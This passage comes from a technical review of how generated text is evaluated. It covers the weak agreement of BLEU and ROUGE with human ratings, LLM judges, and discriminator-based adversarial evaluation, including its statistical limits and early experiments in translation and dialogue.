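Liu and colleagues thought BLEU might do better where a program only has to put given facts into words. Novikova, Dušek and colleagues tested this in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017), using descriptions of restaurants and hotels. An input might specify a name, an area and a moderate price, and the reference would be "X is a moderately priced restaurant in X." Three crowd workers rated each of 2,460 outputs from three generators on whether it gave all the information, whether a native speaker could have written it, and its overall quality.

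Agreement was weak here too. Across all combinations of generator and dataset, the highest correlation between a word-based metric and human ratings was 0.30, for BLEU-1 and informativeness. In that combination, the number of words in the output correlated slightly better with informativeness, at 0.33. For another generator, no word-based metric had a correlation above 0.17 with any of the three ratings.

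Even in a task as narrow as describing hotels, a good sentence can be worded differently enough from the reference that overlap metrics underrate it. Given the input that the Donatello has internet access, the generator wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello". People rated this 6 out of 6. The reference was "the donatello has internet", and the overlap metrics averaged 1.4 on the same six-point scale.

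Novikova and colleagues found, however, that the metrics were better at recognizing bad text. Correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5 among outputs that people rated 2 or lower for informativeness, but barely reached 0.2 among the rest. Overlap scores reliably detect a sentence that repeats "i but i but i but i", because it matches no reference, but they are much less useful for telling a good sentence from an adequate one. Under 7% of the outputs were bad, so most of the data lay in the range where the metrics worked worst.

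Overlap scores appeared to agree better with human ratings for whole systems. In all three datasets, the generator with the higher overlap score was also the one people rated more informative. But each dataset had only two generators, so agreement in all three would happen by chance one time in eight.

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) covers 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Reiter borrowed his standard from medicine, where researchers sometimes measure a substitute, such as the amount of virus in the blood, instead of how long patients live. German assessors of medical treatments accept a substitute only if studies show that it correlates with the real outcome at about 0.70 or more. BLEU mostly met this standard when used to compare whole translation systems. It mostly failed for single translations, and for other kinds of text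 generation it failed for both single texts and whole systems.

Even for translation, where BLEU did well, its agreement with human ratings varied widely from year to year. A yearly translation contest compared BLEU with human rankings of systems that translated news between English and German. For German to English, the correlation was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. For English to German, it was −0.43 in 2009 and 0.83 in 2013. The languages, type of text and general method stayed the same, so the differences must come from the particular systems, texts and raters, or from chance. Reiter concludes that nobody can predict from past studies whether BLEU will work in a new setting. Oliva and colleagues add that the original tests of most metrics differed in their tasks, correlation measures and quality of human ratings, so the metrics' reported correlations are hard to compare.

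Reiter also asks whether a rating is the right thing to predict. A translation is useful if someone can act on it. Only one of the 34 papers correlated system-level BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the text, and those correlations were low or negative. No paper measured how a system affected its users in real life.

### Long answers and trivial baselines

Besides measuring correlation with human ratings, researchers can test a metric by scoring answers they have deliberately made bad, which avoids arguments about sample size or noisy raters. Krishna and colleagues did this for long answers to Reddit questions, using one baseline that repeated the question and another that gave random answers. They submitted both to the public leaderboard. The repeated question scored 16.9 on ROUGE-L and the random answers 15.5, while RAG, a published system that looks up documents before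 it answers, scored 14.1.

Their example about protecting electronics from solar flares shows the problem. The human answer explains how to seal a metal container and scores 18.6. An unrelated answer about fast and slow internet lanes scores 19.4. A generated answer that keeps repeating that shielding is expensive scores highest, at 24.8.

Krishna and colleagues also raised ROUGE-L from 21.5 to 23.2 by lowering their own system's nucleus sampling threshold from 0.9 to 0.6, which makes the output more predictable. That increase is about half the gap between RAG and the next published system that looks up documents, so it would look like progress on a leaderboard. Yet people preferred the human answer over the system's by about as wide a margin at 0.9 (72% to 17%) as at 0.6.

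These human judgments also have limits. Most of the raters were computer science graduate students, who told the researchers that they often knew little about a question's topic. They needed about two minutes to compare each pair of answers, and found the comparison especially hard when part of an answer was right and the rest contradicted it. Their preference for human answers is probably reliable, since the generated ones tended to drift off topic, but they were poor judges of technical accuracy.

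### Large language models

Overlap scores still agree only weakly with human ratings now that models write fluently, according to the most detailed recent test, which is in Arabic. In *BALSAM*, Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues (2025) gave 22 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 254 questions from 13 categories. Three judges rated each answer from 0 to 3 for correctness. The average correlation with their ratings was 0.11 for ROUGE and 0.13 for BLEU, but the correlations varied widely between tasks.

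| Category | ROUGE | ROUGE on extracted answers | BLEU | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Question answering | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| Summarization | −0.39 | −0.75 | −0.19 | 0.93 |
| Creative writing | −0.51 | −0.48 | −0.61 | 0.82 |

The last column is for an *LLM judge*, a language model told to grade the answers. It agreed well with people in every category, so the human ratings can't have been too noisy for a metric to match.

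ROUGE ranked SILMA-9B, a small model, first of 22, although people ranked it 18th. Its answers were short, like the references. When the reference was "Paris", SILMA-9B wrote just that, while other models wrote 25 words or more. Al-Matham and colleagues then had a language model extract the core answer from each output before scoring it. The correlation between ROUGE and the human ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.81 for question answering but hardly changed for creative writing. Where there is a right answer, much of ROUGE's failure came from extra words around it, which can be removed, but a story has no core answer to extract. Earlier studies had mixed these two causes together.

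The creative writing results also show how much a correlation depends on which systems are in the sample. Al-Matham and colleagues published each model's average ROUGE and average human score in this category. Across the 21 models with both numbers, these averages correlate at +0.62. Without the two that people rated lowest, DBRX and Mistral Large, the correlation is −0.47. Those two often failed at the task and shared few words with the references, so they pull the line upward. Among the other 19, which all averaged above 2 out of 3, more overlap went with lower human ratings. (The ROUGE averages cover the whole test set and the human ones only 20 questions, so neither figure is exact.)

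A narrower range of quality weakens correlations in a more general way. Suppose a metric correlates with quality at $r$, and then the spread of quality among the systems shrinks to a fraction $u$ of what it was, while the metric's random error stays the same. The new correlation is

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}.$$

If the spread in quality among the systems halves, a correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.35. The metric has not changed, but it is less useful for choosing between systems. This drop is to be expected as most models become competent and evaluators need to distinguish good systems from slightly better ones. A high correlation from a study with one or two very bad systems is therefore weak evidence of how well the metric compares good ones.

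Some recent results favor overlap scores. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German, compares automatic scores with blind human grades for 45 solutions to legal problems, 15 of them written by language models. BLEU correlated with the grades at 0.70 and ROUGE at 0.68. With only 45 solutions, the 95% interval around 0.70 is wide, from about 0.5 to 0.8, but the correlation is still much higher than any in the dialogue studies. This is probably because German lawyers learn to work through a case in fixed steps with set terms, so good solutions share a lot of wording. BLEU's correlation was lower, from 0.58 down to 0.13, on three other sets of model answers to legal questions, which were similar in size or larger and graded by an LLM judge instead of humans.

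*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) reports low or negative correlations between BLEU and human judgments in tests that include Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian. The correlations fall as the n-grams get longer. The paper also reports that the default ROUGE program removes Cyrillic letters before it counts matches, so it can't score Ukrainian text. A researcher who saw only the resulting scores might mistake them for evidence about the models.

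### Why the scores are still in use

Researchers still use BLEU and ROUGE despite this evidence. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from papers at four major conferences between 2020 and 2025, and had people check samples of the results. Of the 3,334 papers on text generation, about 95% used automatic metrics. BLEU was the most common automatic metric for dialogue, even though the evidence against it is strongest for that task.

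Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to the datasets, most of which come with a single reference, making overlap the quickest thing to compute. Newer metrics that compare meaning have usually been reported alongside BLEU and ROUGE rather than replacing them. Reporting BLEU next to other scores does little harm if nobody bases a conclusion on it. But when Yang and colleagues checked 50 papers by hand, they found that only 21 to 36% of the mentions of a metric specified which quality it was supposed to measure. Readers who don't know what a score is supposed to measure can't look up whether it is valid.

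The larger change is the rise of LLM judges, which under 1% of the papers used before 2023 and 46% used in 2025. That year, 43% used human raters. LLM judges have done far better than BLEU in tests like the Arabic one, but their agreement with people also varies. In a sample of 70 papers, Yang and colleagues found median correlations with human ratings of about 0.4 or less for fluency and coherence. Only 37% of the papers that used an LLM judge reported comparing it with human ratings.

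## What a discriminator's accuracy measures

A discriminator compares a sample of generated texts with a sample of human ones, so it doesn't penalize a good reply for differing from one particular reference. Interpreting its accuracy as a measure of the generator requires some probability theory, most of it older than language models.

### The procedure

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the method for any kind of data. For chat replies, it goes like this:

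1. Collect prompts that each have a human reply, and have the generator answer the same prompts. This gives equal numbers of human and generated replies, each with a label.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to estimate the probability that a person wrote a given text.
4. Have the classifier label each held-out text as human if that probability is above one half and as generated otherwise. Its accuracy is the share of correct labels.
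5. Check whether the accuracy is further above 50% than luck would explain.

Li and colleagues define adversarial success (AdverSuc) as one minus the accuracy from step 4. If the discriminator labels 700 of 1,000 held-out texts correctly, the generator scores 0.3. Higher is better, but only up to 0.5. A score of 0.6 would mean that the discriminator did worse than a coin toss, which points to bad luck or a mistake in the setup rather than a generator that is more human than people are.

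*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) is a recent example of the procedure. The researchers took a pretrained network, DeBERTa-v3-large, and trained it further as a classifier on about 2,000 pairs of human and model responses from three question-and-discussion datasets. They took two precautions that matter for anyone who uses this method. They cut the compared responses to the same number of words, because the model writes more and a classifier could otherwise score well from length alone. They also split the data by prompt, so that no prompt had responses in both the training and held-out sets. Without this split, a classifier that learned to associate a topic with a human response in training may label the model's response to the same prompt as human, which makes the model seem more humanlike than it is.

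Cutting the texts to equal length can remove a real difference between a model's writing and a person's. For example, the classifier can no longer detect that a model answers a casual question with five paragraphs.

### When is an accuracy above 50% just luck?

Statisticians call this a *two-sample problem*, in which they test whether two sets of data came from the same probability distribution. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023) compares 118 relevant methods and sorts them into ten families, one of which uses classifiers. Friedman proposed the classifier approach at a physics conference in 2003, in *On Multivariate Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Testing*. Standard tests work well when each observation is a single number, but they quickly lose power when it has many attributes, because any sample is then too sparse to compare region by region.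 Friedman used a classifier to reduce each observation to one score, then applied a standard test to the scores.

If people and the generator produce texts with exactly the same probabilities, the discriminator has a 1/2 chance of classifying each of $n$ independent held-out texts correctly, and its accuracy is approximately normal with mean $1/2$ and variance $1/(4n)$. For 1,000 texts, the standard deviation is about 0.016, or 16 texts. A discriminator that gets 520 right is only 1.3 standard deviations above chance. Guessing does at least that well about one time in nine, so the result is no real evidence of a difference. A discriminator that gets 560 right is 3.8 standard deviations above chance, which guessing would reach less than once in 10,000 tries.

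The 520 is not evidence that the two kinds of text are the same either. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for the test's *power*, the probability that it detects a real difference. If the discriminator's true accuracy is $1/2 + \epsilon$ and the evaluator accepts a false alarm rate of $\alpha$, the power is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n} - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/2}{\sqrt{1/4 - \epsilon^2}}\right),$$

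where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a true accuracy of 52%, 1,000 held-out texts and a false alarm rate of 5%, this comes to about 0.35. The test would miss the difference about two times in three, and it would take nearly 3,900 held-out texts to detect it 80% of the time.

Every text set aside for testing is one fewer for training. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe this as a trade-off, since a more flexible classifier can find subtler differences but needs more training data. Álvarez-Ayllón, Palomo-Duarte and Dodero (2022), in *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps*, count the split as a disadvantage and consider the method unsuitable for small datasets. Friedman describes a permutation test that avoids the split. The evaluator trains and scores the classifier on all the data, then repeats this many times with randomly shuffled labels. If the real labels give a better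 score than nearly all the shuffled ones, the difference is real. But each repetition means training the classifier again, which takes a lot of computation with a large neural network.

Friedman also warns that such tests will nearly always find a difference if they have enough data, because two distributions are seldom exactly equal. Language models' text certainly differs in distribution from human text, so developers learn little from a statistically significant result. The accuracy itself is more informative. In *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, Chen and Lei (2026) instead test whether two distributions differ by more than a tolerance that the user chooses in advance.

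### The best any discriminator can do

Write $H(x)$ for the probability that a person produces text $x$, and $M(x)$ for the probability that the generator does. A discriminator divides all possible texts into a set $A$ that it labels human and the rest, which it labels generated. It is right about human texts inside $A$ and generated texts outside it. With equal numbers of each, its expected accuracy is

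$$\tfrac12 H(A) + \tfrac12\big(1 - M(A)\big) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big(H(A) - M(A)\big).$$

The largest value that $H(A) - M(A)$ can take is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. To reach it, put into $A$ every text with $H(x) > M(x)$ and no others, because adding any other text would lower the difference or leave it unchanged. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, the amount by which $H$ exceeds $M$ on some texts equals the amount by which it falls short on the others, so

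$$\text{TV} = \max_A \big(H(A) - M(A)\big) = \tfrac12 \sum_x |H(x) - M(x)|.$$

Therefore

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{1 + \text{TV}}{2}, \qquad \text{AdverSuc} \ge \frac{1 - \text{TV}}{2}.$$

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) derives the same limit from the discriminator's errors. For each text, the ideal discriminator picks the likelier source, so it is wrong when the text came from the less likely one. Adding up the smaller of the two probabilities over all texts gives the overlap, which no algorithm can remove. The distance between the two distributions ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when no text can come from both.

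A real discriminator is usually less accurate than the best possible one, which raises the generator's score. Adversarial success is therefore an upper estimate of how well the generator would do against a perfect discriminator. Apart from sampling error, an accuracy of 90% means that the total variation distance is at least 0.8, while 55% means only that it is at least 0.1. With 55% accuracy, the distance may be far larger, because the discriminator may be too weak to find the difference.

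Nobody can compute the distance directly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) replaced tokens with a much smaller set of "meta-tokens" and estimated the distance between the output of four sizes of GPT-2 and WebText, a collection of web pages. The estimate fell with each increase in model size. Merging tokens can hide a difference between two distributions but can't create one, so the true distances may be much larger than the estimates.

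Some studies report *AUC* (or AUROC) instead of accuracy. This is the probability that the discriminator gives a randomly chosen human text a higher "human" score than a randomly chosen generated one. Like accuracy, AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, but the two can differ in between. Together, results from Chen and Lei and from *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) show that the best possible AUC lies between $\frac12 + \frac12\text{TV}$ and $\frac12 + \text{TV} - \frac12\text{TV}^2$, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and generated text. If the best AUC is 0.97, the best accuracy could be anywhere from 0.88 to 0.97.

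### A three-reply example

Suppose people answer "Are you coming tonight?" in only three ways: "yes" with probability 0.4, "no" with 0.3 and "not sure" with 0.3. A model gives the same replies with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4. The best discriminator labels "yes" as generated and the other two as human. It correctly labels 80% of the model's replies and 60% of the human ones, for an accuracy of 0.7 and an adversarial success of 0.3.

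Suppose a weaker discriminator has learned only that "not sure" is typical of people, and labels everything else as generated. It correctly labels 90% of the model's replies but only 30% of the human ones. Its accuracy is 0.6, and the same model's score rises to 0.4.

The table adds three other generators. One matches the human probabilities exactly. Another is the same model with greedy search, which always picks "yes". The last always writes "yes, shall I bring anything?" Suppose every reader prefers this reply, though nobody in the human sample wrote it. The second column gives the chance that a reply is identical to a single human reference, a rough substitute for an overlap score.

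| Generator | Chance of matching one reference | TV | Best accuracy | Adversarial success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same probabilities as people | 0.34 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model, sampling | 0.38 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Model, greedy search | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Always the preferred reply | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two scores rank the first three generators in opposite order, because a discriminator gives low marks to the common answers that overlap scores rate highly. This is the main attraction of adversarial evaluation for a developer worried about bland, repetitive chatbots.

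### What the score rewards and penalizes

A generator scores 0.5 against a perfect discriminator only if it reproduces the human distribution exactly, including people's typos, bad jokes and wrong answers in the right proportions. A model that never makes a spelling mistake is easier to identify than one that makes them as often as people do. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, where a reply that everyone prefers gets the lowest possible score. Adversarial success measures human-likeness, which is the same as quality only as long as the discriminator identifies the generator by its faults.

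Beam search scores poorly for a similar reason. People often write unlikely text, so a discriminator can recognize beam search output by how predictable it is, even when each reply is acceptable. Li and colleagues report adversarial success under 0.1 for most systems with greedy or beam search and around 0.4 with sampling, although some sampled replies made no sense.

Schnell points out that there is no single distribution of human writing. A schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist working in a second language have different habits, and a discriminator could tell them apart too. Schnell cites a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who gave seven detectors of AI text 91 English exam essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the figure fell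 to 11.6%. The detectors seem to have relied partly on how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language often choose predictable words. Another team trained detectors specifically on essays for a graduate admissions test and got near-perfect accuracy, with no sign of bias against non-native writers.

A discriminator's accuracy therefore applies only to the human and machine samples it compares. A generator trained on film subtitles may do well against subtitles and badly against emails, and neither score measures its overall quality. An evaluator also has to train a new discriminator for each generator, because one trained on a different model's output may rely on the wrong features.

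A classifier can score well by relying on trivial clues. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested programs that generate pictures of bedrooms and faces, their classifiers told real from generated pictures almost perfectly, however good or bad the pictures looked, because all the generated ones contained faint checkerboard patterns. The score was therefore useless for ranking the programs. They got more useful rankings after they passed all the pictures through a network trained on natural photographs and gave the classifier only that network's output. Text can contain similar clues, such as an odd space before a comma or a reply that stops mid-word at a length limit. An evaluator can remove them by formatting both samples the same way, but has to decide which differences are trivial, and that decision affects the score.

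A generator that copies random human texts from its training data draws from the human distribution, so a discriminator that judges texts one at a time has almost no way to detect the copying. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that copying would show up in a large enough sample, because some texts would repeat. But the sample has to be very large. If the generator copies at random from a million different texts, 1,000 outputs will contain on average half a repeated pair, and 50,000 outputs about 1,250. More practically, they suggest running the test twice, once against the generator's training texts and once against human texts it has never seen. A generator that has learned to write should do about equally well in both, whereas the outputs of one that copies will look closer to its training texts.

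### Longer texts are easier to tell apart

A small difference in probabilities adds up when the discriminator sees more text. In the three-reply example, suppose it gets several independent replies, all from people or all from the model, and has to label them as a group. The best method is to count how often "yes" occurs, and the model's adversarial success falls as the group grows:

| Replies judged together | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
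|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Adversarial success | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The same model becomes easier to detect as the classifier sees more of its texts. Chakraborty and colleagues show that if the model's distribution differs at all from that of human writing, the total variation distance between them for $k$ independent texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as $k$ grows. They estimate that reliable detection takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ texts, where $\delta$ is the distance for a single text, so a model that halves its distance from human writing needs about four times as much text to be detected. This estimate describes the hard case, in which many probabilities are each slightly off. If 1% of a model's texts contain a phrase that people never use, $\delta$ is at least 0.01, but 300 texts are enough to catch the phrase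 95% of the time.

The difference between the two sources can also grow only so quickly as the number of texts increases. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) uses coupling, a standard technique that pairs the two sources so that their texts coincide as often as possible. A single pair of texts can coincide with probability $1 - \delta$, and $k$ independent pairs can all coincide with probability at least $(1-\delta)^k$. The distance for $k$ texts is therefore at most $1 - (1-\delta)^k$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and ten texts, the distance is under 0.1, so no discriminator can be right more than 55% of the time.

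Chakraborty and colleagues tested the effect of length by having GPT-2 continue 500 news articles and 500 Wikipedia passages from their first 50 tokens. The estimated AUC of the best possible detector was 58% when they compared single words and 97% when they compared runs of six words. Part of this rise is probably an artefact, because most six-word runs occur only once in a sample of this size, so even two sets of human articles would have few in common. Their tests of real classifiers on held-out text are better evidence, and those classifiers also did better on longer texts.

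In another test, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 73% with one text to 97% with two. In theory, a second independent text would raise it only to about 81% if the classifier's scores were roughly normal. One possible explanation is that some texts appeared in pairs in both the training and test data.

The sentences of one story are not independent, so a story of 20 sentences contains less evidence than 20 separate replies. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent texts and find that a discriminator needs more of them than it would if they were independent. Schnell adds that extra text never makes the best possible discriminator less accurate but may not improve it, and that the error is not guaranteed to fall to zero without further assumptions about how human and machine writing differ.

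Adversarial success for one-line replies therefore can't be compared with adversarial success for whole stories. A weak generator of short replies may well score higher than an excellent generator of long texts.

### Why the discriminator needs the prompt

Suppose half of all prompts are "Where are you?", which people answer with "at home", and half are "What time is it?", which they answer with "about five". A generator answers each question with the reply to the other. If the discriminator receives only the replies, "at home" and "about five" appear equally often in the human and generated samples, and the generator gets a perfect score of 0.5. If the discriminator also receives the prompts, it can label every reply correctly, and the score falls to 0.

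In general, when people and the generator answer the same mix of prompts, the distance between their prompt-and-reply pairs is

$$\text{TV}_{\text{pairs}} = \sum_q p(q)\ \text{TV}(H_q, M_q),$$

where $p(q)$ is how common prompt $q$ is, and $H_q$ and $M_q$ are the distributions of human and generated replies to it. The distance between the replies alone can't be larger than this and may be much smaller. Li and colleagues gave their discriminator the preceding conversation along with the reply. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* withheld the prompt, so its classifier can judge whether a response is written the way people write, but not whether it answers the question.

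The prompts must not reveal which replies are human and which are generated. If the human replies come from work emails and the generated ones from a chat app, a discriminator can succeed by recognizing the topic, and even a perfect generator will get a low score. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, study the general problem of testing whether two groups respond in the same way to the same input, when the inputs may be more common in one group than in the other. They prove that this is fundamentally harder than comparing two ordinary samples. If the input varies continuously and nothing else is known about the data, any test that keeps its false alarm rate at 5% will detect a real difference at most 5% of the time, however large the difference.

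The theorem doesn't literally apply to prompts, because they are made of separate words, but the same difficulty arises because most prompts in a real dataset occur only once. With a single human reply to each, nobody can compare the two distributions prompt by prompt, so using a discriminator relies on the assumption that similar prompts get similar replies.

Lee and colleagues propose reweighting the data as one solution. If a kind of prompt is twice as common in the human sample as in the generated one, each generated reply to it counts double, both in training and when calculating accuracy. However, the weights have to be estimated, and the test becomes unstable when some are very large.

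Someone evaluating a text generator can usually avoid the problem by running it on the same prompts that people answered. Chen and Lei do the equivalent for programs that predict a label from an input. They take the real inputs, have the program produce a new label for each, and train a second classifier to distinguish the real input-label pairs from the artificial ones. Because the inputs are identical, any difference the classifier finds must be in how the program responds to them.

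A discriminator that is given the prompt may still not use it well. It can detect odd wording from the reply alone, but detecting that a fluent reply doesn't fit the question requires some understanding of both. Chen and Lei point out that a classifier doesn't have to be perfect to detect that two samples differ. Scoring a generator requires more than that, because if the discriminator can't recognize an irrelevant reply, writing one won't lower the generator's score.

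## The first experiments with discriminators as judges

Researchers used classifiers to judge generated text years before anyone called it adversarial evaluation. Like BLEU, the idea came up early in machine translation.

### Machine translation in 2001

Corston-Oliver, Gamon and Brockett (2001) observed in *A machine learning approach to the automatic evaluation of machine translation* that people can easily tell a machine-translated sentence from a human one, and can usually explain how. To see whether a program could do the same, they ran 100,000 Spanish sentences from software manuals and help pages through Microsoft's translation system. They mixed the output with the 100,000 published English translations, trained a classifier on 180,000 of these sentences and tested it on the other 20,000.

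The classifier was a decision tree, which sorts a sentence through a series of tests, such as whether it has more than a certain number of pronouns. The tree could use 46 features. Some measured *perplexity*, which is how poorly a language model predicts the words of a sentence. The others described grammar, such as the length of noun phrases or the share of function words like "the" and "of".

| Features | Held-out accuracy | Adversarial success |
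|---|---|---|
| All 46 | 82.89% | 0.17 |
| Perplexity only | 74.73% | 0.25 |
| Linguistic only | 76.51% | 0.23 |

Corston-Oliver and colleagues proposed that developers keep the features fixed, train a new classifier on each version of the system, and treat falling accuracy as a sign that the translations were becoming more like human ones. The features have to stay fixed because, as the table shows, the same translations score 0.17 or 0.25 depending on which features the tree uses. The amount of training data also affects accuracy. With only 2,000 training sentences, trees using all the features reached between 75% and 79%.

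They mainly wanted to find out what to repair. Their viewer let a developer click on the end of any branch of the tree and read the sentences classified there. In a simplified version of the tree, the best predictor was the distance between pronouns, followed by the number of second-person pronouns and the number of function words. Disagreement between subject and verb didn't help, because the translation system already enforced agreement. A support vector machine, another type of classifier, was about one percentage point more accurate, but they preferred the tree because a person can read it.

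The decision tree did not use the Spanish original, so it could not penalize a fluent mistranslation. Corston-Oliver and colleagues claimed only to measure fluency. They tested only one version of one system, so they could not show whether the tree's accuracy falls as translations improve.

Aharoni, Koppel and Goldberg (2014), in *Automatic Detection of Machine Translated Text and Translation Quality Estimation*, tested whether classifiers are less accurate at telling machine translations from human ones when the machine translations are better. They used 13 French-to-English systems that people had already rated in a translation contest, and trained a separate classifier for each system on 3,000 of its sentences and the 3,000 matching human translations. Classifiers were less accurate on the systems that people rated higher, with a correlation of about −0.88, and ranking the systems by classifier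 accuracy matched the human ranking on 66 of the 78 pairs of systems. With unrelated human sentences in place of the matching translations, the correlation weakened to about −0.75.

One system didn't fit the pattern, because people rated it poorly but the classifier had trouble detecting it. The system built its translations from grammatical structures, while the classifier used only function words and parts of speech. When Aharoni and colleagues switched to features that describe sentence structure, the correlation measured using unrelated human sentences strengthened to about −0.91. They chose those features after seeing the exception, so this figure probably overstates the correlation somewhat.

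A classifier that ranks whole systems well may still grade single sentences poorly. Gamon, Aue and Smets (2005), in *Sentence-level MT evaluation without reference translations*, trained a classifier on technical documents translated from English to French, and it labeled 77.59% of held-out sentences correctly as human or machine. They then used its probability that a sentence was human as a grade for 500 sentences that people had rated. The grades correlated with fluency at 0.09 and with overall quality at 0.12. BLEU, which used a reference translation, correlated with overall quality at 0.58.

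A classifier can be good at separating two sources and still be useless for grading the output of one of them. If nearly every machine translation has the same odd habit, the habit identifies the machine but says nothing about which of its sentences are worst. The classifier's grades did add something to a language model's perplexity score, which correlated with fluency at 0.34 alone and 0.42 when multiplied by them. (A similar classifier that Kulesza and Shieber built in 2004 agreed better with people, but it compared each translation with references.)

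### Sentence endings from novels

In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) used discriminators to compare two generators on a different task. They removed the last 20% of each sentence taken from e-books, mostly fiction, and had each generator fill in the missing words. One generator was an ordinary recurrent language model, which writes a word at a time. The other was a *variational autoencoder*, which first picks a vector to represent the whole sentence and then writes words to fit it. The researchers used discriminators because calculating the probability each generator assigned to the true endings would have taken far too much computation.

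They called it *adversarial error*, the gap between the discriminator's accuracy and 50%:

$$\text{adversarial error} = \text{accuracy} - 0.5 = 0.5 - \text{AdverSuc}.$$

Lower is better for the generator, and the worst possible result is 50 percentage points.

The data consisted of 320,000 sentences, half of them original and half with a generated ending, and the researchers kept a tenth for testing. They trained two discriminators, one that used only which words a sentence contained and a recurrent neural network that processed the words in order. The last column of the table shows a more conventional score, based on the probability that a separate language model gave to the completed sentences. A lower score is better there too.

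| Generator | Error, word-based discriminator | Error, neural discriminator | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent language model | 28.32 | 38.92 | 46.01 |
| Variational autoencoder | 22.39 | 35.59 | 46.14 |

Both discriminators were worse at detecting the autoencoder's endings. With about 32,000 test sentences, even the smaller gap, 3.33 points, is far too large to be due to chance. The generators were almost equal on likelihood, with the recurrent model slightly ahead. Its endings were often stock phrases such as "he said", to which any language model assigns a high probability. The discriminators could detect that these phrases occurred too often.

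The recurrent model was at a disadvantage in this task. Both generators wrote from right to left, so the recurrent model had to generate the end of the sentence before processing the beginning. Its beam search kept 15 partial texts, which restricted its final token to the same 15 candidates every time. Bowman and colleagues chose the task partly because it would expose this weakness. In a standard test of next-word prediction, the autoencoder did slightly worse than the recurrent model. The discriminators' results are therefore evidence that the autoencoder was better at filling in endings, not that it generated better text in general, and nobody rated the endings by hand.

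The neural discriminator was more accurate than the word-based one on both generators (88.9% and 85.6%), but its accuracy differed less between them.

### Replies to emails

Kannan and Vinyals were the first of these researchers to apply the method to dialogue. They trained their generator the same way as the one behind Google's Smart Reply, then kept it fixed while they trained a recurrent network as the discriminator. The discriminator was given an email and a reply. In half the examples a person had sent the reply, and in the other half it was sampled from the generator. The discriminator was right 62.5% of the time, which is an adversarial success of 0.375.

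To find out what the discriminator relied on, they took 100 donated emails and sampled 100 replies to each. They ranked the replies once by the discriminator's score and once by the probability the generator gave them. The discriminator's scores rose strongly with length. Earlier researchers had documented that generators of this type get the length of replies wrong, so the discriminator had detected a real fault. But it relied on length too much and gave high scores to long replies that didn't make sense.

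Among replies of the same length, the generator's and discriminator's rankings were practically unrelated, with an average Spearman correlation of −0.02. For an email with the question "Are you going to Matt's party on Sunday?", the generator's most likely one-word replies were "Yes", "No" and "yes", while the discriminator ranked "Ya", "Maybe" and "Yeah" highest. The discriminator also tended to rank "Thank you!" low.

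Even an ideal discriminator gives a middling score to a common reply that people and the generator write equally often, so a correlation near zero does not mean the discriminator failed. If it had given low scores to likely replies in general, the correlation would have been clearly negative. So its low scores were probably limited to certain stock phrases that the generator overused.

Kannan and Vinyals admitted that they had no evidence that a model that fools the discriminator would also do better with human raters. They also observed that discriminators are worse at detecting sampled replies than those from beam search, although people had generally found that some search gives the best replies. A developer who chose a decoding method by how well it fools the discriminator might therefore pick the one that users like less. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz (2021), in *On the Use of Linguistic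 Features for the Evaluation of Generative Dialogue*, repeated the objection four years later. They added that a trained evaluator can overfit to the domain of its training data, or to the way its bad examples were produced.

The translation, novel and email experiments show that a discriminator can find real faults without human ratings. The classifiers' only labels recorded whether a person or a machine had written each text, and those labels cost nothing to collect. This is a considerable advantage with private data such as Smart Reply's emails. However, the researchers already knew about most of these faults. Corston-Oliver and colleagues had chosen many of their features because of problems they had noticed in the output. A discriminator that revealed a fault nobody had suspected would be more impressive.

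### Giving people the same task

In *Adversarial Evaluation for Open-Domain Dialogue Generation*, Bruni and Fernández (2017) compared a discriminator with people doing the same job, which none of the experiments above did. They showed people one or two lines of conversation followed by a reply, and asked whether the reply was the real next line.

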